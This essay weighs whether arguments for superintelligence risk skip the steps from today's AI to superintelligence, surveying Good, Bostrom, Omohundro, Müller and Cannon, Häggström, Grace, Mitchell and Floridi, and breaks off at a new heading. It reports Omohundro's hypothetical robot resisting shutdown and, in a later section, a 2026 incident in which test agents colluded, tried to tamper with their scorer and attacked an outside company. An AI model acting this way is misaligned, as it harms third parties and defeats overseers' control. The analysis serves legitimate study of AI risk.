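# Do arguments for danger from superintelligent AI skip the steps that lead to superintelligence?

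## What steps lead from today's AI to catastrophe, and which are said to be missing?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The best-known argument for taking this risk seriously involves superintelligence, roughly a machine that far outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. In the argument, developers build such a machine, it pursues something other than what they wanted, and they cannot stop it because it plans and invents better than they do.

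Some critics grant that machines can pursue goals and that a superintelligence, if anyone built one, might well be dangerous. But they raise the missing-steps objection that nobody has explained how today's goal-directed machines would turn into a superintelligence.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, published in autumn 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport responds to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport complains that Yudkowsky "never makes the case" for how anyone would create a superintelligence before explaining why it would be bad. He compares Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining why anybody should expect one. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument, makes a milder criticism. The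 reviewer agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but wishes the book had spelled out and defended its other assumptions.

### What training produces

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, often billions of them, with fixed rules for turning an input into an output by way of those numbers. At the start the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. Developers choose a measure of success. For a language model, the measure in the first phase of training is how much probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next in a piece of text. Later it may be whether a program that the model wrote passes its tests, or which of two answers people prefer. A computer works out, for each number in the list, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number went up slightly, and then adjusts it:

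new value = old value + step size × slope of the score

It repeats this many times on new examples, which is what optimisation means in training. The resulting skills come from whatever arrangement of numbers happened to score well, rather than being written in by hand.

The fact that an optimising process produced a model does not show that the model itself optimises anything. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan considers a natural definition of optimisation: a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle lid meets this definition, since it keeps far more water in the bottle. Yet the lid is just a rigid object, and the aim of keeping the water in was its designer's. Filan admits that this example is not fully convincing, because a lid is so simple that "rigid object"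 describes it better than "optimiser", so he adds the example of his liver. His liver is complicated, and it keeps his bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be, because without it he would die and earn nothing. It still seems wrong to call it a maximiser of his income.

Filan worries about what might happen when developers use rewards to select a controller, a network that takes in observations and returns actions. The controller might itself search for actions that score well on some internal metric that has so far closely tracked the reward. Its behaviour would look fine until the metric and the reward diverged. Filan would like a definition of optimisation that people could apply by inspecting a system's internal workings, without running it. Looking back on his post later, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

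*The ground of optimization* treats Filan's cases differently. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A lid doesn't qualify, because it stays unscrewed if someone unscrews it, but a chess program does, because it looks for another route to checkmate when it meets an unexpected reply. The chess program therefore counts as goal-directed in the sense that an observer can predict it well by assuming that it picks actions to bring about some outcome. Machines can clearly pursue goals in this way, but we can't tell from the word "optimisation" whether a particular training run will produce a machine that does, or which goal it will pursue.

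### Intelligence and goals

Writers on the subject use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal that the system takes as given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". General intelligence is the ability to handle the full range of cognitive tasks that people handle, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence at chess but no general intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted in Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so breadth is part of the definition.

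Arguments for danger rely heavily on two claims about goals, both of which Bostrom states. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the sand grains on Boracay as its only aim, or making paperclips. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis implies that a machine smart enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be wise enough to be good.

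The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same means are useful for very different goals. An agent with a long-term goal can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It has a similar reason to prevent changes to its goals, because a future self with different goals would stop working towards the current ones.

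Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the instrumental convergence thesis explains how a superintelligence would come to exist. Bostrom says explicitly that orthogonality is a claim about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Instrumental convergence applies to agents that already have "a sufficient level of intelligence". Both theses are about what to expect from a very capable agent once it exists, so a reader could accept both and still have no view on whether anyone will build one.

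### Good's two sentences

The classic account of how a superintelligent machine might arise is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers kept this outline. Chalmers's *The Singularity* describes each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the explosion as a "chain of events" that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

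Good defines his machine as one that already far surpasses everyone at all intellectual work, so his argument doesn't explain how people would get to such a machine. His next step is sound, because design is intellectual work and the machine would therefore be better at it than people. He then says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this requires a further premise about how the gains continue. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first, however many generations followed. Good gives no reason in these two sentences to rule that out. He mentions control only in the next sentence, where he adds the proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it in check.

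The passage is a small part of Good's paper, which is more than fifty pages long. In most of the paper, Good tries to work out the earlier steps by considering how a machine might represent meaning and recall information. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### The path in six steps

With today's methods as the starting point, and with Good's compressed moves pulled apart, the path looks like this:

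1. Training yields competent systems. Optimisation against a chosen measure produces models that do useful work.
2. These systems pursue goals. Some of them choose actions to bring about outcomes, and keep doing so when circumstances change.
3. Their competence becomes general. Skill on the tasks they trained on extends to the full range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones.
4. They can do AI research. The range comes to include the work of designing and training better AI systems.
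5. Their research compounds. Each improvement helps to produce the next, and the gains do not fade out.
6. The result far exceeds people and escapes their control. The systems become superintelligent, with goals that conflict with human interests, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off.

Hardly anyone now disputes step 1. Good's argument begins after step 3. He derives step 4 from the definition and asserts step 5. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are used mainly at step 6, to explain why a superintelligence might have harmful goals and resist correction.

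The steps could happen in a different order. A system could contribute to AI research before its competence was fully general, since AI research is only one kind of work. There are also other conceivable routes to superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2021) lists some from the literature, including a complete emulation of a human brain on a computer. A commenter under Newport's essay, who studies the safety of superintelligence and doubts that language models will lead to it, argues that people could discover the algorithms that brains use and run them faster and at larger scale on chips, without self-improving machines. If he is right, superintelligence would still be possible if step 5 failed and there was no intelligence explosion, but it would presumably take longer.

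### Three forms of the objection

Müller makes the general complaint in one sentence of a survey, a handbook chapter whose manuscript dates from April 2020. He writes that, despite some efforts, the assumptions behind the story of superintelligence and singularity "have not been investigated in detail". (The singularity, in this literature, is the point after which self-improving AI develops beyond human control and becomes hard to predict.) His complaint does not cover work published since. He does name one assumption, observing that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension along which any two agents can be ranked. He adds that neither man discusses intelligence at any length in his own books.

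Critics who say that steps are missing can mean three different things.

Critics who say a step is missing may mean that a key word changes meaning between steps, so the argument looks complete only because the same word appears throughout. Müller and Cannon, for example, contend that the standard argument needs "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in the claim about loss of control and instrumental intelligence in the claim about orthogonality. Häggström (2021), replying to them, grants that their reconstruction captures an important aspect of how many researchers in the field think. If a charge like this is right, new data can't repair the argument. Somebody has to restate it with one meaning throughout and then check whether the premises are still believable.

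Critics may instead mean that the steps connect but one of them lacks evidence. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines mathematical results meant to establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power, which would support step 6. He argues that the leading results face five challenges. Newport disputes step 4. He says that believers, when pressed, fall back on an AI slightly smarter than people that builds a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a "sleight-of-hand", since nobody knows how to make current systems capable of building new, cutting-edge systems on their own. He added that the best coding models struggled to go much beyond basic demonstrations. He was describing the models of 2025, and later models have gone further. Objections based on missing evidence can become outdated as new evidence appears.

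The remaining complaint is that the argument assumes a growth rate. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds three ingredients in careful accounts of the singularity: superintelligence, acceleration, and discontinuity, a turning point beyond which human affairs can't continue as before. Authors differ on which quantity accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil the computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and for others economic output. Kurzweil, as Müller recounts, extended the doubling of computing power about every two years since 1970 and arrived at a singularity in 2045. Müller agrees with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth, but thinks that equating intelligence with processing power has obvious weaknesses. Inferring a trend in intelligence from a measured trend in chips requires an extra premise linking the two. And if Müller is right to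 doubt that intelligence has a single dimension, it is unclear what its growth rate would measure. The complaint is strongest against step 5, because whether research compounds depends on how the gains from each round compare with the difficulty of the next.

### Impossible, distant and unexplained

People who make the missing-steps objection often also claim that superintelligence is impossible, or that it is possible but so far off that nobody need think about it yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to the sceptics, covers "impossible" and "too far off" under separate headings. It puts the complaint that no clear path leads from current tools to general AI under a third heading, about people who are unsure of something and conclude that they need not worry. The commenter under Newport's essay draws much the same division, asking whether Newport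 thinks that superintelligence can never happen, that it is more than twenty years away, or that it might or might not arrive within twenty years. The commenter says each answer would need a different defence.

Someone who says superintelligence is impossible needs to name a principle that no machine could get around and explain why it doesn't apply to the human brain. Someone who says it is distant is making a forecast and needs to give reasons for the date. A critic who says only that the path is unexplained has made neither claim, and could consistently think that superintelligence might arrive in ten years by a route nobody has described.

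The gap in the argument does not by itself justify ignoring the subject, though Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy tend to read their opponents as saying it does. Müller says that the assumptions lack detailed investigation, but also that so large a risk deserves discussion even from people who think it very unlikely. Newport won't worry about superintelligence until someone convinces him it is close, just as he wouldn't worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks until someone convinced him that cloning was close. This puts the burden of proof on those who warn of the danger, a position that needs its own argument.

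## How would a machine built to pursue one goal come to reason about everything?

The standard example of a machine with a single goal is a chess-playing robot, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro uses to open *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He thinks it would do these things without being programmed to, simply because it has a goal.

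Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, spells out the reasoning. The robot has a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes, and this one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if the robot takes the action × utility of the outcome)

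Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and a technician is on the way to unplug it. If it does nothing, it will win none of them. If blocking the technician has a one in ten chance of working, blocking gains it 100 games on average, so the robot blocks. Its utility function includes no penalty for hurting the technician. The robot would also seek more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It would resist anyone who tried to make it care about draughts as well, since it would then play less chess.

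Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to the claim that if you want to play good chess and can't play when you are switched off, you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, but that very smart people still argue against it.

The conditional is hard to fault, but the formula sums only over outcomes the machine represents, and the machine can choose only among the actions it has. In an ordinary chess program, the outcomes are board positions and the actions are legal moves, so the program can't represent a technician unplugging the computer or choose to block him. A computer a thousand times faster would search more positions and play better chess, but its calculations still wouldn't include the technician. By calling his robot rational, Omohundro assumes it already has a model of the world that includes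 plugs and people. He doesn't explain how a chess program would acquire such a model.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, makes the most extreme version of this point. Its author grants, for the sake of argument, that a chess algorithm has a goal, but argues that the goal has meaning only within the search space, the set of possibilities that the designers gave the program to look through. A strategy outside that space is therefore impossible by definition. The author thinks it begs the question to reply that designers could widen the space. In the author's example, it would be no surprise if a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants killed its opponent after being taught chess.

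This seems right about chess programs, but the author concedes a lot with the drone example. If a wide search space would make the danger real, then the question is whether anyone will build a machine with one, and no definition can settle that. The author doubts that a fully general search space would be manageable, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. That is a doubt about engineering, and new machines can provide evidence for or against it.

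### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon turn the puzzle about chess into a charge against the whole argument for existential risk. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk for humanity.

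They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises use the word in different senses.

A defender might say that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the argument doesn't really switch between the two. Müller and Cannon answer that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's intelligence, while a machine that escapes human control would have the other parts too.

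Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning throughout. One possible meaning is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. To save the orthogonality thesis, a defender would have to say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, don't do so, never revise their goals afterwards, or revise them but fail to act. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect, revise and act, so one would expect an intellect that greatly exceeds ours to be able to do so too.

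If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis stands, but the singularity claim becomes the weak point. AlphaZero already outplays every human at chess and Go but threatens nobody. Müller and Cannon ask what it lacks that would make it dangerous. More of the same ability would only improve its play. A chess program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like, so it would need something other than greater skill at chess to reason about anything else.

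### Frames

Müller and Cannon describe what is missing as the ability to change frames. A frame is the set of things a system treats as relevant to the problem it is solving. The word comes from the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify what is relevant in a situation. People change frames all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it and let the child win, or may notice that something more important than chess needs doing.

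Müller and Cannon's other example is an army. A foot soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out. This takes skill, but his problem remains more or less "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what matters. She may decide to withdraw and lose this battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon object to describing both people simply as problem solvers, since only the general has to choose between frames.

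Omohundro's robot changes frames when it turns its attention from the board to the technician. The coffee-fetching robot imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell does the same when it realises that it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine capable of realising this has more than instrumental intelligence. They see no reason why it wouldn't go on to ask whether its goal is any good.

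To make the oddity vivid, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. They list four thoughts that the standard argument lets it have and ten that the argument seems to rule out. Some of them, in paraphrase, are:

| Thoughts open to the system | Thoughts closed to the system |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing well than by bribery. |
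| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| The more of the world I control, the better my chances. | World domination may involve suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would help me win. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

The line between the columns looks arbitrary to them, because a machine that can reason its way from playing Go to robbing a bank should also be able to reason that Go isn't all that matters. They allow that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals, and that someone might design a system in the middle, but they don't pursue the idea.

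Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that a defender could add. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They say that people who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is that a machine might see that its goal was wrong and still have no motivation to change course. A defender who relied on this second assumption would have to show that moral insight can come without motivation, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

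The list mixes different kinds of thought. The thought that domination would make people suffer is largely a prediction, and a machine could hardly plan to dominate the world without predicting how people would respond. But the thought that some things matter more than Go is a ranking of goals, and a machine could still rank Go first even if all its predictions were right.

### Häggström's reply

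In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

A machine can even give up its goal for instrumental reasons. He imagines a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, captured by a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts the captor's goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. It has reflected on its final goal and changed it while thinking only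 about paperclips.

Häggström then takes up the AlphaGo+++ list. Calling a thought accessible could mean that the machine can consider whether it is true or that the machine can come to accept it. Every thought on the list is accessible in the first sense, because a superintelligence can consider anything that people can. But being able to consider a thought doesn't guarantee being able to accept it. Häggström adds the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which becomes harder to accept as intelligence rises because it is false.

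He treats "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" the same way. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, the number of wins stays the same, so killing everyone has zero utility. The claim is therefore false by the machine's standard, and the machine is intelligent enough to work that out.

Häggström first lets the machine define "utility", but his argument also covers definitions that don't depend on its goal. The claim could mean that killing all humans would break more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could agree that the claim is true in either sense and still carry on, since its goal involves neither.

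He also considers the four ways to deny that a superintelligence would reform itself. He says it could certainly reflect on its goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be a superintelligence. It would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines a machine's goal as what the machine acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect. People seem to reflect more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would reflect even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and says the answer may depend on the machine's design.

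Häggström's main argument is that a machine considering a new goal can judge it only by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice would produce. Except in special cases like the captor's deal, it will keep its present goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't apply some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

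Häggström later admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. The assumption would fail if moral facts exist independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute every part of it. He is sceptical of it but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and he accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about goals.

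People might not be safe even if the Tall Order holds. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Häggström also reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead to one of several stable goals, which would give designers a limited choice.

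He concludes that the Tall Order should be given a probability between zero and one, which reduces the risk without removing it. For example, someone might first estimate the risk assuming the Tall Order is false. If they then give the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, and assume there is no danger if it is, they should cut their estimate by 30%.

### Revising a goal and widening a frame

Häggström's use of a single meaning of intelligence seems to answer the charge that the argument changes its subject halfway. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that Müller and Cannon class as instrumental. It includes the breadth that the singularity claim needs and leaves open what the goals are. If the argument uses this definition throughout, the remaining doubts are about whether its premises are true.

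It is unclear whether a wide-ranging reasoner would revise its goals. Häggström's account is persuasive for a machine with one explicit goal that it applies consistently. Müller and Cannon's evidence comes from people, who are not like that, and Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals. Someone who gives up counting sand presumably also wanted other things, such as company or an easier life, and counting sand got in the way of them. A trained model may be closer to this person than to the paperclip maximiser, since its developers adjust its numbers to improve a score and don't write a utility function into it. It would then be more likely to revise its goals than Häggström's argument suggests. But nothing so far shows that the new goals would be better for people than the old ones. Müller and Cannon's argument requires reflection to lead to good goals, and the Tall Order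 is one of the few suggestions about why it would.

The other doubt is about how the machine came to reason about so many things, and Häggström offers little on this. He assumes that his Go player is superintelligent, so it can already think about banks. He says that theorists of his school will readily explain how such a machine arrives at robbing one, but that explains only how it uses its ability to reason broadly. A reader could agree with everything he says about goals and still ask why a Go program would know what a bank is.

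Omohundro's drives also don't explain how a narrow program could become a broad one. He expects a goal-seeking machine to gather information and redesign itself, but he notes that it needs a precise model of its own design before it can do so. A program that represents only a chessboard has no such model and no reason to build one.

### How much goal-directedness is enough?

A machine could also have a very wide frame and not use it. To be dangerous in the way Omohundro describes, it has to persistently use what it represents to pursue a goal. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that this follows from the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed machines.

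Part of Grace's complaint is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves one utility function. Such a machine would usually have reason to control nearly everything, since nearly everything could be of some use to it. Grace makes exceptions for goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. She uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards an outcome in many circumstances but doesn't take every opportunity to bring it about. Exact utility maximisation takes more computation than any real machine could do, so every existing goal-directed system, people included, is at best a pseudo-agent.

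Machines differ greatly in how goal-directed they are. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and one that also controls the windows is a little further along. A system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, influencing the culture and building a vast mining empire is towards the other end. Grace also describes a household robot made from a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house very reliably, but it wouldn't discover strange new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

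Companies have a commercial reason to build goal-directed AI, because customers would rather hand over an objective than plan every step themselves. But if a strong maximiser does damage whenever its user states the objective slightly wrong, customers also have a reason to prefer systems that are much less goal-directed. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

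Theorists also appeal to coherence arguments, which say that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so to become more like a utility maximiser. Grace agrees that there is some such pressure but doubts that it reliably makes agents more like utility maximisers. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent and corrects this by rating them equally, it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed corrections are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

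Even if every pressure pushes machines toward goal-directedness, nobody has established how strong each pressure is or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. An argument that identifies the pressures without measuring them can't show whether they will produce a dangerous machine within a given time.

This is a fair criticism of the chess robot, which sits at the extreme end of Grace's range. She doesn't claim that the gap can't be filled, and she says she doesn't know what sort of entity training most naturally produces. In 2022 she guessed it was something like the rule-following robot. She also suggested that if the gap mattered, demand might be mostly for systems like the text generator GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about, and AI systems might rarely do anything shocking. Developers have since built large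 numbers of language-model agents, and some have done shocking things.

### Agents that start with a wide frame

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task and writes out some reasoning and a command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. The model learned to predict text about almost everything people write about, which includes power supplies, banks and the marking of exams. So for this kind of machine the chess puzzle runs the other way round. Omohundro starts with a goal and needs the machine to acquire a view of the world. With a language model, training supplies a broad stock of information about the world, and the particular task comes later. (Whether that breadth amounts to general intelligence is a separate matter, and benchmark results bear on it.)

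An incident in July 2026 shows what such an agent may treat as part of its problem. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent's instructions were to use one specific weakness in its target, but the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators worked from the agents' messages and some 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

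Many of the agents had turned their attention from the software they were working on to how their test was scored. METR sampled 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and used their written reasoning to classify their reasons, allowing several per agent. The reasons included learning about the scoring program or getting access to it for 97 agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for 89. When METR assigned each agent a single main motive, it was the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, also says the most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked in order to trick it or tamper with it.

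The agents had read a research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the permitted weakness. They put great effort into getting past such a check, though METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran it. A chess program, by contrast, has no representation of who records the result of the game.

METR also found thoughts like those in the closed column of the AlphaGo+++ list. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulating a person, although METR thinks the same agent probably joined the attack. Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

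Häggström predicts roughly this pattern, in which a machine can have ethical thoughts but mostly doesn't act on them. But his machine ignores them because it has a single clear goal, and these agents had no goal that clear. METR reports that they often had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would serve their objective. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that other agents could learn from the result, and some ended their own runs in the process. Omohundro does say that losing one copy matters less when many are running, but he expects each copy to keep protecting itself in most cases. On Grace's range, the agents look like pseudo-agents, persistent and inventive but far from consistent maximisers. They still did real harm to an outside company, so some kinds of damage require less than utility maximisation. The incident doesn't show whether the same is true of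 a catastrophe.

A single case is enough to show that an agent with a narrow task can come to treat its examiner as part of the problem, and can act on this against its instructions, but not how often this happens. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came from agents selected by searches for their connection to the incident. The impossible tasks also pushed agents towards cheating. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and had not intended to release. METR delegated much of its reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other 5%, and found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

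METR's inquiry also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks a fuller inquiry should settle, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The answer affects how much the case supports instrumental convergence, which is a claim about machines with very different goals. If training rewarded high scores however the agents got them, an interest in the scorer may be close to what the developers selected for. That interest would then be weak evidence that a machine with an unrelated goal would go after the same thing.

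## Does progress on many tasks add up to general intelligence?

An agent built on a language model starts with a far wider frame than a chess program. But step 3 of the path, general competence, needs more than a wide frame because it includes tasks nobody prepared the system for. Researchers have improved AI at one task after another since the 1950s, and critics have objected for almost as long that such gains don't add up to general intelligence.

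The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

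The monkey gains height, but it can't climb past the top of the tree, and getting to the moon takes some other method. So the objection could be right even if every reported gain in AI is real. But the comparison doesn't show whether current AI methods have a similar limit. The first liquid-fuelled rocket, which Robert Goddard launched in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, yet it was a step towards the moon. To show in advance that AI research is more like the monkey's climb than Goddard's rocket, a critic has to name something that general intelligence requires and current methods can't supply.

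Critics have sometimes chosen poor examples of tasks machines can't do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus for supposedly arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. The optimists have a poor record too. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s, industry put its hopes in expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by human experts. These systems broke down in unfamiliar situations because the experts relied on knowledge they didn't know they had, so they never included it in the rules.

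### What Mitchell and Floridi say is missing

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy as one of four common mistakes about AI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the main obstacle is common sense. She includes in this the basic, perhaps innate, knowledge that infants have of space, time, causality, objects and other agents. She also includes people's ability to form general concepts from particular cases, draw analogies with earlier experience, and apply what they learned in one situation to another. In 2021 she wrote that "no one yet knows how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines".

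She also suspects that intelligence depends on having a body. Research in neuroscience and psychology suggests that people think about abstract matters partly with the systems they use to sense and move, and that emotions and a sense of self are closely connected with the rest of human intelligence. She therefore distrusts Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which is brilliant at planning but seems to lack common sense. Häggström's answer to Müller and Cannon applies here too, since the maximiser could understand what people want without being motivated by it. Her evidence is also about humans, so it can't show by itself that a machine would need the same connections.

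High test scores don't reassure her, because a model can get them by learning shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Researchers often name a test after the ability they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension, and the press then announces that computers read better than people. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which she warned that people who say a program is "reading" when it extracts information from text may come to believe that it does much the same thing as a human reader.

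Mitchell also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades, which people find easy, was much harder for AI systems than Go, which DeepMind's researchers had described as one of the most challenging domains. Charades was harder because it takes acting, language and an understanding of other minds. A good test of general intelligence would therefore use tasks that ordinary people can do and that machines haven't practised.

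The philosopher Luciano Floridi is more dismissive. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he compares the future of AI to a dark room where people panic about monsters when they should turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He says human-like AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", since "we have no idea how we might begin to engineer it". One reason he gives is that people understand so little about their own brains and intelligence.

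A longer version from 2015, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, contains the missing-steps objection almost word for word. Floridi complains that believers move from real technologies to imaginary ones, and that it "remains unclear" how superintelligence would evolve from a car's ability to park in a tight spot. He grants that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but says the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

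Mitchell thinks machines lack particular abilities, while Floridi thinks engineers lack a method, so different evidence could change their minds. Mitchell's case would be weaker if a machine showed that it could form abstractions and apply them in new situations. Floridi already expects machines to outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", so another good score wouldn't change his mind. He would say a dishwasher washes dishes without thinking about them. But an argument about danger depends on what a machine can do, and a lack of understanding would make a machine safer only if it limited what the machine could do.

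### How training could produce general skill

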